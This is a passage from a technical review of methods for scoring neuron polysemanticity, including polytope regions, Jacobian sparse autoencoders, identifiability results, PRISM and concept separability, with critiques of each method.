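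*Using fMRI to examine nonlinear mixed selectivity tuning to task and category* distinguishes three kinds of selectivity. A neuron with pure selectivity responds to a single variable. A neuron with linear mixed selectivity responds to several variables whose effects add. In a neuron with nonlinear mixed selectivity, the effect of one variable depends on another, and an analysis of variance finds an interaction.

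*Distributed processing of color and form in the visual cortex* describes an analysis of prefrontal recordings from monkeys performing a memory task. The population's activity had more independent dimensions when single neurons mixed conditions nonlinearly than when they were pure or mixed conditions linearly. The extra dimensions let a linear classifier, which adds up weighted activations and applies a threshold, separate the conditions in more ways.

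Nonlinear mixing makes a neuron hard to score, but it can also make the neuron more useful to the rest of the network. For example, two on/off features produce four conditions, which we can assign to two classes in 16 ways. If all neurons are pure or linearly mixed, a linear classifier can produce only 14 of these assignments. The other two separate the conditions where exactly one feature is present from the rest. Adding an AND neuron makes them possible, because f1 + f2 − 2 × AND is 1 when exactly one feature is present and 0 otherwise. A max neuron works equally well.

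To test for an interaction in recordings, researchers measure a neuron many times under each combination of conditions, then check whether the interaction is larger than random variation between trials would explain. *Reservoir Computing Properties of Neural Dynamics in Prefrontal Cortex* applied such a test to a simulated network with fixed recurrent connections. In 30 simulations of 1,000 neurons each, about 99.9% of the neurons showed a significant interaction at a threshold of 0.05.

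A test that almost every neuron passes isn't much use for comparing neurons. Almost every neuron would probably pass in Plettscher's observed models too, where activations have no random variation and even a tiny interaction is detectable. The interaction's share of the variance would be more informative than its statistical significance.

Results from biological recordings are more varied. *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity in the Dorsolateral Prefrontal than Posterior Parietal* reports only limited nonlinear selectivity in both brain areas, though more in the prefrontal area. *Sequential neuronal processing of number values, abstract decision, and action* reports that, when animals compared numbers, some neurons were mixed and others were selective only for a number or only for the decision. The *New insights* review, however, describes linear mixed selectivity as marginal in recordings.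 These findings are compatible if many neurons are pure, but they don't support the general claim that nonlinear mixing dominates.

### Several features or one conjunction

Under the statistical definition, the fMRI paper counts a "grandmother" cell as a form of nonlinear mixed selectivity. The cell in its example responds only to the combination of "female", "actress" and "blonde-haired". Someone interpreting an artificial network would more likely call the neuron monosemantic, since one short description covers everything that activates it.

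Suppose the three features are independent. If each is present half of the time, the variance of the conjunction splits into seven equal parts: three effects of single features, three interactions of two features, and one interaction of all three. Each feature's total index is 4/7, and the score is 3. If each feature is present only 10% of the time, the interaction of all three accounts for 73% of the variance, but the score is still 3, even though the neuron detects a single thing in both cases.

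There is a strong case for counting a conjunction as one feature. Unlike a polysemantic neuron, a neuron that responds only when all three features are present doesn't respond to any of them alone. Most interesting features are also combinations of simpler ones. For example, a perfect circle detector would look extremely polysemantic if we scored it against individual pixels.

On the other hand, if we can define compound features freely, we can count any neuron as monosemantic. "At least one of f1 and f2" is also a short description, and if we count it as one feature, the max neuron detects a single feature. In the extreme case, every neuron represents the feature "whatever activates this neuron", and the score is always 1.

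The feature model can limit this freedom. If one of its hidden neurons computes the conjunction, the conjunction is a feature by definition, and we can score the observed neuron against features at that level. We shouldn't simply add the conjunction to a list that already contains its components, because they determine it completely, so there would no longer be a unique way to divide the variance. If the feature model doesn't contain the conjunction, a score of 2 for the AND neuron is correct, but we should report the on/off responses with it, because they distinguish a conjunction from the max neuron's response to either feature.

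### Mutual information and disentanglement scores

Mutual information measures how much knowing a feature's value reduces our uncertainty about the neuron's activation. It is 0 only if the two are independent, so it detects the V neuron's dependence on f1. But it ignores the size of an effect. Suppose a neuron's activation is f1 + 0.001f2, and each feature is either 0 or 1 with equal probability. The activation determines both features exactly, so each has one bit of mutual information with the neuron, although f2 has almost no effect on the activation.

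Mutual information also misses pure interactions when it is calculated one feature at a time. With the same on/off features, a neuron whose activation is |f1 − f2| has no mutual information with either feature alone, but one bit with the pair. For continuous activations, the estimate also depends on the method used to group the values or approximate their distribution.

*A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations* (Eastwood and Williams, 2018) instead trains a model to predict each feature from all the neurons in a layer, and records how important each neuron is for each prediction. It then divides each neuron's importances by their sum to get the neuron's shares. The neuron's disentanglement score is 1 minus the entropy of these shares, with the entropy scaled so that its maximum is 1. The score ranges from 0 for a neuron that matters equally for all the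 features to 1 for a neuron that matters for only one.

This score measures how useful a neuron is for recovering the features, not how the features affect the neuron. The result depends on the type of predictor and on the other neurons in the layer. If two neurons carry the same information about a feature, a predictor that favours few inputs may use only one and assign no importance to the other. Adding a neuron to the layer can therefore change another neuron's score, even though that neuron responds to every feature as before.

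## Look for regions or coordinates in which the mapping is linear

Measures based on shares of variance avoid derivatives because a nonlinear neuron's derivatives change from point to point. Another approach is to try to recover the linear case, either by dividing the feature space into regions where the neuron is linear or by describing the network in terms of different features, for which it is closer to linear everywhere.

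### Exact derivatives inside each region

In a ReLU network, two feature points have the same gradient if every gate is in the same state at both. Black and colleagues write these states as a string of 0s and 1s called the spline code. They call a set of inputs with the same code a polytope, because flat boundaries enclose it. Inside a polytope, the network is affine.

Their polytopes divide a layer's inputs. If the encoder is also a ReLU network, we can add its gates to the code and divide the feature space in the same way, so that n(m(f)) is affine in each region. With a smooth nonlinear encoder, the feature space generally has no such regions, though the observed model is still affine in each polytope of its own inputs.

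The regions are convex, so the straight line between any two points of a region stays inside it. The derivatives therefore give the exact effect of any change within the region, however large. We can also calculate how far a feature fi can move before the derivatives stop being exact. Until the first gate switches, every gate's input is linear in fi, so its current value and slope determine where it would reach 0. For example, the max neuron f1 + ReLU(f2 − f1) has gradient (0, 1) at (0.2, 0.3). The gate's input there is 0.1 and falls by as much as f1 rises, so the gradient is exact until f1 reaches 0.3.

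Switching a feature fully on usually crosses a boundary between linear regions. If f2 is 0.5, raising f1 from 0 to 1 raises the max neuron's activation by 0.5. The derivative with respect to f1 is 0 while f1 is below 0.5 and 1 once it is above, so neither region's gradient gives the on/off response.

### A table of scores

A table describes the max neuron exactly. In its columns for sparse features, each feature is again present with probability 0.3 and uniformly distributed when present.

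| Feature points | Share, uniform features | Share, sparse features | Gradient | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f1 larger | 50% | 25.5% | (1, 0) | 1 |
| f2 larger | 50% | 25.5% | (0, 1) | 1 |
| Both equal | 0% | 49% | Undefined | Undefined |

Knowing the regions makes the shares exact, but to turn this table into a single number, we still have to choose whether to average the scores or average the gradients first.

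The table itself is more informative than either average, but for larger networks it becomes far too long. Black and colleagues point out that the number of polytopes grows exponentially as one adds neurons, though more slowly than one might expect. In Plettscher's experiment with 32 features, the first hidden layer of the observed model has 128 gates and 10 inputs. According to the standard formula for dividing a space with flat cuts, these gates can produce up to

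C(128, 0) + C(128, 1) + … + C(128, 10) ≈ 250 trillion

regions, where C(128, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the 128 gates. The 3,200 training examples can fall into at most 3,200 of them. If nearly every example has a region to itself, the table is just a list of local gradients.

Many of the regions may also be redundant. The neuron 1/2 + ReLU(f1 − 1/2) − ReLU(1/2 − f1) has two regions, but it equals f1 in both. Merging regions with the same gradient removes such duplicates. Black and colleagues suggest also treating a group of neighbouring polytopes as one unit. Neighbours differ in only one gate, so they should transform their inputs similarly unless some weights are unusually large. For a polysemanticity score, this would mean grouping feature points with similar gradients and reporting each group's score and share of the data. The number of groups would depend on how similar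 the gradients have to be.

### What the polytope lens predicts about polysemanticity

A direction is a weighted combination of neurons, and a single neuron is the simplest case. Black and colleagues' view of networks, which they call the polytope lens, explains a polysemantic direction as one that passes through several regions that are each monosemantic. The max neuron is a small example of this.

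To test this, they clustered activations from one layer each of InceptionV1 (an image classifier) and GPT-2 Small (a language model), then inspected the images or texts in each cluster. Most clusters had one recognisable theme, such as a kind of animal, DNA strings or an emotional state. Clustering by spline code also produced coherent groups, although the code records only which gates are open.

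They then took directions from a factorisation of GPT-2 Small's activations in one layer and checked which clusters each direction matched. If a strong version of the lens were correct, a direction's meaning would change as it crossed boundaries, but most of these directions appeared monosemantic across all the regions. This result favours using a single score per direction. It also makes the evidence for the explanation indirect, since most of the directions they examined were not polysemantic to begin with.

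Two further predictions concern the boundaries:

- **Boundaries should separate meanings.** In InceptionV1, Black and colleagues counted the gates that differ between two images and divided by the distance between their activations. This density was slightly but significantly higher for images of different classes than for images of the same class. The gap grew in later layers and was absent in an untrained network.
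- **Dense boundaries should mark where a direction stops meaning the same thing.** When Black and colleagues scaled an image's activations down, they found a dense layer of boundaries about halfway to zero. When they scaled the activations up, the predicted class often changed in places with few boundaries, which the lens had not predicted.

So crossing many boundaries is neither a reliable sign that a neuron's meaning has changed nor necessary for such a change. Black and colleagues are unsure whether the benefits of the polytope lens outweigh its main drawback, that directions have a meaning only locally.

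### Learn features with sparse derivatives

One can change the coordinates instead of dividing the space. *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (Farnik, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) does this for the MLP layers of language models. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer is the part of a Transformer that passes each token (a word or piece of a word) separately through a hidden layer of neurons.

They train two sparse autoencoders, one on the layer's inputs and one on its outputs. Each describes an activation vector with a few dozen active features out of tens of thousands. This gives a function from the strengths s1, s2, … of the input features to the strengths t1, t2, … of the output features: decode the input features, run the MLP layer, and encode the result. The Jacobian of this function is the matrix of its partial derivatives. The training loss is

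input reconstruction error + output reconstruction error + (λ/k²) Σij |∂ti/∂sj|,

where k is the number of active features in each autoencoder (32 in most of the experiments) and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty pushes most derivatives towards 0, so that each output feature depends on few input features.

With about 32,000 features on each side and 1,000 tokens in a batch, the full Jacobians would have around a trillion entries. Farnik and colleagues compute only the 32 × 32 derivatives between active features. The rest are 0 by construction, because each autoencoder sets all but its k strongest features to 0. Farnik and colleagues justify this by noting that switching on another feature would make more than k active, which the autoencoder can't produce.

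This convention affects polysemanticity scores. An output feature's sum-to-maximum score can't exceed 32 at any one token, and absent features can't contribute to it. Suppose the AND neuron were an output feature, with f1 at 1 and f2 at 0. Its activation would rise as soon as f2 became present, but the recorded derivative with respect to f2 would be 0. The score also misses absent features that would suppress an output feature.

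On three Pythia models with 70 to 410 million parameters, the method produced far fewer large derivatives than ordinary sparse autoencoders did. Reconstruction was only slightly worse, and the features scored about the same on an automatic test of interpretability. In one of the strongest connections in the largest model, the input and output features both respond to the first part of negative contractions, such as "didn" in "didn't" or "couldn" in "couldn't".

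### How Farnik and colleagues tested linearity

A small derivative implies a weak connection only if the function is close to linear. Farnik and colleagues tested for linearity by choosing an active input feature and an active output feature at a real token. They varied the input feature from 0 to at least 5, with all other input features fixed, and recorded the output feature's strength. The median strength of the input features was 2.5, so these were large changes.

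Of 10,000 such curves, 88% were linear. Another 10% had the shape of a JumpReLU, which is 0 up to some threshold, then jumps and continues as a straight line. The remaining 2% had neither shape. The jumps presumably come from the output autoencoder, which sets a feature to 0 when it is not among the k strongest.

In a second test, they lowered the input feature by 1 and compared the resulting change with the derivative. In the largest model, the size of the derivative predicted the size of the change almost exactly for 97.7% of 10 million pairs. In the smallest model, most of the pairs for which this prediction failed had a derivative near 0 but a large change. The input feature in these pairs was typically just above the jump, so lowering it by 1 switched the output feature off.

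These numbers are encouraging, but they describe curves for one feature at a time, and a function can be linear in each feature separately without being linear overall. For f1f2, every such curve is a straight line, but the gradient is (f2, f1), so the score is 2 at (0.5, 0.5) and 1.1 at (1, 0.1). Showing that a score has one value would also require showing that the slopes stay the same when the other features change.

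For each pair of features, Farnik and colleagues recorded the size of the derivative at every token where it wasn't 0. Averaged over pairs, the standard deviation was about a quarter of the mean size in the two smaller models and about a third in the largest. The size therefore varies considerably between tokens, but not arbitrarily. The median pair was active together at only two to six tokens, depending on the model, so these averages probably understate the variation.

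### Does the penalty create the linearity?

One objection to these results is that training features for sparse derivatives may select ones that happen to make the function look linear. Two comparisons address parts of this objection.

Farnik and colleagues ran the linearity test on ordinary sparse autoencoders, which have no penalty on derivatives, and found a noticeably lower share of linear curves. They concede that their method adds some linearity, so the 88% is partly due to the method and not only to the language model.

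They also trained both kinds of autoencoder on models with random weights. The derivatives were much sparser in the trained models, and the penalty made a bigger difference there, so the sparsity reflects something the models learned. But this comparison didn't test linearity, and the near-linearity might not be learned. Changing one of 32 active features may shift the inputs of most hidden neurons only slightly, which would leave the curve nearly straight even in a random network. Repeating the linearity test on the random models would show whether their curves are nearly straight too.

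Sparse derivatives are useful only if the network needs only a few connections. *SCALAR* (Fillingham, Gordon and colleagues, 2025) tests this by removing connections. It ranks the connections between two autoencoders using integrated gradients, keeps only the strongest, and measures how much the model's output changes. The SCALAR score is the area under the resulting curve, and lower is better. It reflects both the number of connections that matter and the quality of the reconstruction.

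In a language model with 216,000 parameters, the derivative penalty improved the total score across the MLP layers by 8.5%, a small gain for a method designed to make connections sparse. The score improved by 24% and 10% in the two middle layers but got 14% worse in the last. In the first layer it was about seven times as high, though the scores there were tiny and Fillingham and colleagues suspect the penalty was badly tuned.

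Their own alternative, the Staircase autoencoder, lets each layer reuse the features of earlier layers. Across entire Transformer blocks, its score is 63% better when divided by the number of possible connections, but 29% worse without that division. On GPT-2 Small, the improvement with division is 39%.

None of this gives a score for an individual neuron, because the outputs here are learned features, each of which combines many neurons. Even if an output feature depends almost linearly on its inputs, the hidden neurons that compute it can be as nonlinear as before.

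### When training recovers the features

The methods so far search for linearity in a trained network. Theorists have also studied when training produces linearity. In their work, "identifiability" means that any network that solves the task perfectly must represent the true features, up to some simple transformation.

Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process*, prove such a result for ordinary classifiers. In Plettscher's terms, their generator is the encoder m. They assume that:

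- each feature point lies on a sphere of radius 1, where the examples of each class scatter around a centre according to a von Mises–Fisher distribution, the sphere's counterpart of a normal distribution;
- there are enough class centres, and they are sufficiently spread out;
- the encoder never maps two feature points to the same input;
- the network is continuous, ends in a linear classifier, and reaches the lowest possible value of cross-entropy, the standard loss for classification.

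The layer before the classifier is then a linear function of the features.

The reason is fairly simple if all classes are equally common. Let r be the activations of that layer, wc the classifier's weights for class c, and vc the centre of the class. Cross-entropy is lowest when the network outputs the true class probabilities. Under the assumed distribution, the log ratio of the probabilities of classes c and c′ is κ(vc − vc′)·f, where κ measures how tightly the examples cluster. The network's log ratio is β(wc − wc′)·r, where β is a scaling factor. At this minimum, the two log ratios must be equal for every pair of classes. With enough classes, these equations determine r, and because κ(vc − vc′)·f is linear in f, so is r.

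In simulations that met the assumptions, Reizinger and colleagues trained classifiers and fitted a linear function to predict the features from r. The linear function explained 99.8% of the variance with 5 features, 97.2% with 10 and 82.1% with 20, but only 65.5% with 5 tightly clustered features. On benchmark images with known factors such as position and size, the correlation between predicted and true values ranged from 0.71 to 0.99 for a convolutional network. The theorem concerns perfect training, so it doesn't predict how quickly recovery gets worse in practice.

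*From superposition to sparse codes* (2025), by Klindt and colleagues, uses the theorem as the first step in a larger argument. If a layer is linear in the features, its activation for a pink elephant contains a contribution for "pink" and one for "elephant", and we can then try to separate them with sparse coding. Klindt also co-authored the theorem and advised Plettscher's thesis.

Plettscher's networks don't meet the assumptions. Their features are sparse and lie in a cube, not on a sphere around class centres. More fundamentally, any continuous encoder from 32 freely varying features to 10 inputs must map some different feature points to the same input values.

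### Why single neurons can remain nonlinear

Even where the theorem holds, it covers only the layer before the classifier. Earlier layers have to undo a nonlinear encoder, which they can't do with linear neurons alone. The theorem also can't apply to a layer of ReLU neurons, because a linear function that is positive at one point of the sphere is negative at the opposite point, and a ReLU neuron's activation is never negative.

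In the layer that the theorem covers, each neuron has a constant gradient, so its polysemanticity score is exact. The score can still be high, because the theorem allows a neuron to be any linear mixture of the features.

The experiments also measure something slightly different from what a score needs. They test whether the features are linear functions of the neurons, but a score needs the neurons to be linear functions of the features. Consider a layer with three neurons: the max neuron, ReLU(f1 − f2) and ReLU(f2 − f1). A linear readout recovers both features perfectly, because

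f1 = max(f1, f2) − ReLU(f2 − f1) and f2 = max(f1, f2) − ReLU(f1 − f2).

Yet all three neurons are nonlinear. This can't happen if the layer has as many neurons as features, since we could then invert the readout. Real layers usually have many more neurons than there are features to test.

Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) study this gap in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* They passed two features through 256 fixed random cosine functions and then through a ReLU network with a linear output layer. With about 100 hidden neurons or more, a linear readout recovered the features almost perfectly even when the network was untrained. They therefore also measured how much of the hidden layer's variance is a linear function of the features. With 1,024 neurons, this share was about 20% in untrained networks. Training the network to report the features raised it to 78%, and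 adding a penalty on large weights raised it to 99%.

In a trained network of this kind, 2,000 test points fell into an average of 1,988 regions, so almost every point had a different spline code. A network can therefore have thousands of regions and still be almost linear in the features, which is a strong argument against using the number of regions to measure nonlinearity.

Known features explain less of the activations in vision models that weren't trained to report them. DINOv3, a large image model, processed synthetic scenes with 12 known positions of people and animals. A linear readout explained 88% of the variance in the positions, but the positions explained only 18% of the variance in the model's activations (2% with random weights). Across all the models and datasets, the known features never explained much more than half as much variance as the best linear arrangement could.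 These low shares don't prove that the neurons respond nonlinearly to the positions, because the unexplained variance also includes the models' responses to other properties of the images.

With synthetic features, this ambiguity disappears. A neuron in Plettscher's observed model depends only on the features, so any variance that a linear fit leaves unexplained must come from nonlinearity. With uniform features, the fit explains 100% of the variance for f1 + f2, 75% for the max and AND neurons, 50% for the V neuron and 0% for |f1 − f2|. Computing this share takes one regression per neuron, and reporting it next to a score would show how far the neuron is from the case in which the score is exact.

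## Score the neuron from the examples that activate it

Measuring how close a neuron is to linear requires knowing the feature values, as do nearly all the scores so far. In most trained networks nobody knows the true features, so researchers can't differentiate the neuron's activation with respect to fi or switch fi on and off. But they can record the neuron's activation on each example in a large collection of images or texts, then check whether the examples that activate it all have one thing in common or fall into several different groups.

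Three recent methods turn this inspection into a number. *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (Gupta and Kumar, 2025) groups the image patches that activate a neuron most strongly. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (Kopf, Feldhus et al., 2025) uses a language model to describe groups of texts that strongly activate a neuron. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (Fereidouni, Haider et al., 2026) compares a neuron's activations across texts with different labels.

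| Score | What replaces the features | A high score means | Causes or correlates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polysemanticity Index | Clusters of image patches | Polysemantic | Correlates, plus patch swaps on ten neurons |
| PRISM | Descriptions of text clusters | Monosemantic | Correlates, plus a test on newly written texts |
| Concept separability | Labels in a dataset | Monosemantic | Correlates, plus tests that suppress neurons |

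### What the strongest examples reveal

Looking at the examples that activate a neuron most strongly requires no assumption of linearity, because applying any increasing function to the activation leaves the order of the examples unchanged.

This approach also distinguishes the max neuron from the AND neuron, even when the features are uniform and their shares of variance can't. The max neuron's strongest examples form two groups, because each example needs only one feature close to 1 and the other can take any value. The AND neuron's strongest examples all have both features close to 1, so they form a single group, and a neuron that detects a conjunction therefore counts as monosemantic.

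But the linear neuron f1 + f2 has the same strongest examples as the AND neuron, because both rank them by f1 + f2. It would look monosemantic too, even though either feature alone activates it. Its score also depends on how often the features occur together. Suppose each feature is present independently with probability 0.001. Among a million examples, about 2,000 contain exactly one of the two features and about one contains both, so nearly all of the linear neuron's 50 strongest examples contain a single feature, and they fall into two groups. The neuron's gradient is (1, 1) in both cases, so a method that handles nonlinearity can miss the exact answer that the gradient gives for a linear neuron.

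### The Polysemanticity Index

Gupta and Kumar study ResNet-50, an image classifier, using pictures from the 200 classes of Tiny-ImageNet. Their neurons are channels, each of which applies the same filter at every position in an image. For each channel, they take the 50 patches with the highest activations and convert them to vectors with CLIP, a model that gives images and matching captions similar vectors. They divide the patches into between two and five clusters, choosing the number that separates them best, and compute three components:

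- S measures how well the clusters are separated. If a patch has an average distance a from its own cluster and b from the nearest other cluster, its value is (b − a)/max(a, b). S is the average over all patches, or 0 if that is negative.
- Q is the normalised mutual information between the clusters and the image classes. It is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they match perfectly.
- D measures how clearly one can name the clusters. For each cluster, it takes the similarity of the best-matching caption minus that of the second-best, and then averages these gaps.

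Gupta and Kumar compare each of the index's three components with 20 randomised versions. They subtract the mean of these versions, divide by their standard deviation to get z, and compute 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The index is the product of the three results. A neuron at chance level on every component scores 0.5³ = 0.125, and one two standard deviations above chance on every component scores about 0.68. The index therefore measures confidence that the structure isn't random. It doesn't count features, so a neuron with four clusters won't necessarily score higher than one with two.

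The index separates real from randomised neurons with an AUROC of 0.987 in layer 4, the later of the two layers studied, and 0.940 in layer 3. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen real neuron scores higher than a randomly chosen randomised one. The comparison contains no neurons known to be monosemantic, so it doesn't show how well the index separates polysemantic neurons from monosemantic ones, since the patches that most strongly activate a perfect dog-face detector are also far from random.

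Gupta and Kumar's description of the randomisation for S also has a problem. They say they rotate the patch vectors, but a rotation preserves all distances, so the clusters and the value of S stay the same. The calibrated S should then be close to 0.5 for every neuron. But they report an AUROC of 1.000 for S alone, which suggests that the calculation differed from the description.

A different weakness of D is that its formula doesn't compare the clusters with each other. Two clusters that both clearly show dog faces could each have a large gap between captions. The 1,602 captions also cover only 267 concepts, each worded six ways, so the two best matches may express the same concept.

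The examples are still plausible. The strongest patches of one high-scoring channel split about evenly between column-like structures and foliage, while a lower-scoring channel responds consistently to dog faces. But the ranking of neurons is unstable. Rankings based on 40 patches correlate at only 0.42 with those based on 50, and values of D computed with a different text encoder correlate at about 0.21 with the original values.

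Layer 4 has markedly higher scores than layer 3, which Gupta and Kumar interpret as polysemanticity increasing with depth. The difference could also come from the components of the score. Q uses object classes, and most of the captions for D are based on class names. Layer 4 channels tend to respond to objects and their parts, while layer 3 channels respond more to textures such as fur and stripes. A channel that mixes two textures could score low because the labels don't describe textures.

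To test whether a patch's content affects a neuron's activation, Gupta and Kumar replaced the most activating patch in an image, for ten high-scoring neurons in layer 4. A patch from the same cluster raised the activation by 0.15 on average, relative to the neuron's typical range. A patch from the neuron's other cluster lowered it, as did one from an unrelated neuron. These changes show that content does affect the activation, but the drop with the other cluster is odd because its patches are also among the 50 that activate the neuron most. If the neuron responded to both features regardless of their surroundings, either kind of patch should keep it highly active.

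### PRISM

PRISM applies a similar procedure to language models. Kopf and colleagues select 1,000 texts from the top 1% by average activation, convert them to vectors, and divide them into five clusters. For each cluster, Gemini 1.5 Pro, a large language model, gets the 20 most activating texts, with the most activating words highlighted, and writes a short description of what they share. The "polysemanticity score" is the average cosine similarity between the vectors of the five descriptions, so it is high for monosemantic neurons.

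The number of clusters is always five, even for a neuron with a single feature. Comparing the descriptions partly makes up for this. For one autoencoder feature, all five descriptions were about time, so its score was high. *SPICE*, which studies image models, criticises fixed cluster numbers as a manual heuristic that makes such methods less general.

Kopf and colleagues also test whether the descriptions are accurate. For each description, a language model writes ten new texts that contain the concept, and the researchers check whether these activate the neuron more strongly than 1,000 random texts do. This is the closest PRISM comes to an on/off response, although the new texts also differ from the random ones in other ways. The table shows the average AUROC (0.5 is chance) for about 60 neurons or autoencoder features per model.

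| Model and unit | Best of five descriptions | Mean of five descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, neurons | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, neurons | 0.71 | 0.52 |
| GPT-2 Small, autoencoder features | 0.57 | 0.51 |
| Gemma 2, autoencoder features | 0.54 | 0.43 |

An earlier method with one description per neuron got 0.64 on GPT-2 XL. The best-of-five score of 0.85 has an advantage in this comparison, because taking the highest of five noisy scores raises the average even if the descriptions are no better. PRISM gets 0.75 with a single cluster. Having several descriptions may still help, but by less than the difference between 0.85 and 0.64.

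The means matter more for the polysemanticity score, which uses all five descriptions. For Llama, the average description hardly predicts activation. Five poor descriptions can make a neuron look polysemantic if they differ from one another, or monosemantic if they are similar. Gemma's autoencoder features had the most monosemantic scores in every layer examined, but their descriptions were the least accurate.

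In a small study, seven people labelled the clusters of eight neurons or autoencoder features and rated how similar the labels were for each one. Their ratings agreed well with the PRISM scores. For a polysemantic neuron in GPT-2 XL, for example, the human rating was 0.40 and the PRISM score was 0.38. This supports using a language model to write and compare the labels. The study can't show that the clusters cover everything the neuron responds to, because the people and the model saw the same texts.

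Scores based on strong activations leave out weaker ones. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) compared neurons with features from transcoders, networks that imitate an MLP layer using sparse features. It found the two about equally interpretable at their strongest activations, but neurons were noticeably less interpretable when the examples covered the whole range of activations. The dataset also determines which concepts a method can find, as *DUNE* (2026) points out for image models.

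### Concept separability

Fereidouni and colleagues use the entire distribution of activations instead of only the strongest. Their concepts are labels that come with a dataset, such as the four news topics world, sports, business and science. For a neuron and k concepts, let pi be the distribution of its activations on examples of concept i, and let M be the average of these distributions. The concept separability score is

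√[(H(M) − (1/k) Σi H(pi)) / log₂ k],

where H is the entropy in bits. The numerator inside the root is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. The score is 0 if the neuron has the same distribution for every concept and 1 if none of the distributions overlap. Fereidouni and colleagues interpret high scores as monosemantic, since a neuron's activation then reveals which concept is present.

That interpretation conflicts with the usual definition of polysemanticity. Suppose a neuron's activations cluster tightly around one level for each of the four topics:

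| Activation for world, sports, business and science | Separability score |
|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 |
| 1, 5, 1, 1 | 0.64 |
| 1, 5, 5, 1 | 0.71 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1 |

The neuron that stands out only for sports scores lower than the one that stands out for both sports and business, and the neuron with a different response to every topic scores highest. Fereidouni and colleagues make an exception for neurons that are active for only one concept and always give them a score of 1. In the original language models, all neurons are active on all inputs, so only the autoencoder features they are compared with can benefit from this exception.

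On five datasets, the neurons of Gemma-2-2B had average separability scores between 0.31 and 0.41, while the features of its best sparse autoencoder had averages between 0.45 and 0.71. An overlap count that doesn't use the separability formula also suggests that autoencoders reduce mixing. Among the 80 neurons with the highest mean activation for each part of speech, about 38% were shared by all four parts of speech in the original model, compared with about 18% in a smaller autoencoder.

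The score measures correlation. Suppose a neuron's activation equals f1, which is always 0 or 1, and a second feature, f2, agrees with f1 in 90% of examples. Changing f2 alone doesn't affect the neuron, but if we use the presence and absence of f2 as the two concepts, the neuron's separability score is 0.73.

Fereidouni and colleagues intervene on neurons by weakening activations that are typical of one concept, then measure how much the model's accuracy drops for that concept compared with the others. Interventions were more selective in layers with higher average separability, with a correlation of 0.77. This is good evidence that the score is useful for controlling a model. However, a polysemanticity score concerns what causes a neuron's activations, and this experiment tests only their effect on the output.

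### Words with several meanings

A language-model neuron can look polysemantic because it responds to a single word with several meanings, such as "bank" in texts about money and in texts about rivers. *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2025) uses such words to evaluate autoencoders. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (Ait Hou and Hwa, 2026) measures how much the words themselves contribute to overlap between activations.

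They chose 407 nouns and verbs from a corpus with human-annotated word senses and formed pairs of sentences. The target words in a pair have either the same form or different forms, and either the same meaning or different meanings, which gives four conditions. In each sentence, they recorded the activations of an MLP layer's hidden neurons at the target word, and then computed the cosine similarity within each pair. Their measure of the word's contribution is

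R = (same word, different meaning − different word, same meaning) / (same word, same meaning − different word, different meaning),

where each term is the average similarity in that condition. If R is positive, sharing a word produces more overlap than sharing a meaning.

R was positive in all nine models, which had between 110 million and 70 billion parameters. In the largest, Llama-2-70B, the similarity was 0.117 for the same word with different meanings and 0.076 for different words with the same meaning. In GPT-2, R fell from 0.74 in the first layer to 0.29 in the last. If the effects of word and meaning are additive, the word's share of the combined effect is (1 + R)/2, which is about 87% in GPT-2's first layer and 65% in its last.

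These numbers describe whole layers. For individual neurons that standard scores flag as polysemantic, about 57% of the pairs of activating inputs shared a word form. This figure covers only inputs with ambiguous words and is not the share of neurons that were misclassified. When Ait Hou and Hwa corrected the scores of neurons that reliably detect particular words, only 6.5% of the flagged neurons in GPT-2's layer 6 lost the label, and 10.4% did on average across layers. They consider these figures conservative lower bounds because the correction covers only the 50 strongest detectors per word.

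They also removed the directions in activation space that best capture word form. Removing 20 directions lowered R from 0.65 to 0.41 in GPT-2 and from 0.59 to 0.29 in Pythia-1B. With 50 removed, sharing a meaning produced more overlap than sharing a word. But the reported details are inconsistent. Similarity supposedly rose for the same word with different meanings and fell for different words with the same meaning, which would have widened the gap between them. The numbers fit only if both changes went in the opposite direction.

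A neuron that doesn't distinguish two senses of a word doesn't necessarily detect the word, since a neuron with constant activation wouldn't distinguish them either. Ait Hou and Hwa describe an autoencoder feature that responds about equally to both senses of 232 different words and is active on 47.5% of all inputs. They conclude that it encodes word form, but a feature that responds to so many unrelated words doesn't identify any one of them.

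A defender of example-based scores could also reply that a word is a legitimate feature, so a neuron that detects "bank" is monosemantic whatever the word means in context. Ait Hou and Hwa mainly object to treating such a neuron's activations as evidence of superposition.

PRISM is especially prone to this problem. Its clustering can put financial banks and river banks into different groups, and its descriptions are supposed to give overarching concepts instead of quoting words. But PRISM already highlights the words that activate the neuron most, so Kopf and colleagues could check whether the same word recurs across clusters. Ait Hou and Hwa recommend a similar check for autoencoder features.

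Word forms can raise or lower a neuron's concept separability score. A neuron that detects "match" may score low because it responds similarly to sports reports and other texts. One that detects "goalkeeper" will separate sports from other topics even if it represents only the word. Fereidouni and colleagues could remove this influence by comparing different senses of the same word.

The Polysemanticity Index avoids the problem of words by using image patches, but visual patterns raise a similar problem. CLIP separates columns and foliage into two concepts, yet a neuron might respond to vertical lines in both. Gupta and Kumar could test this by generating patches that have vertical lines but no columns or foliage. If these patches activate the neuron just as strongly, its two clusters come from a single visual feature.

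## Which feature points and which units should count

Scores built from examples use only images or texts that exist, but for scores built from derivatives, on/off responses or variance, we must decide which feature points are possible and how much of a feature counts as one unit. These decisions are easy to overlook when all features are independent and run from 0 to 1, as in most of the examples so far. But Plettscher's features are often not independent, and features in real networks have no predefined unit.

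### When one feature depends on others

In three of Plettscher's four nonlinear experiments, the feature model has more than one hidden layer. The largest model has 128 features in layers of 64, 48 and 16, and each feature in the second or third layer is a ReLU of a weighted sum of the features in the previous layer.

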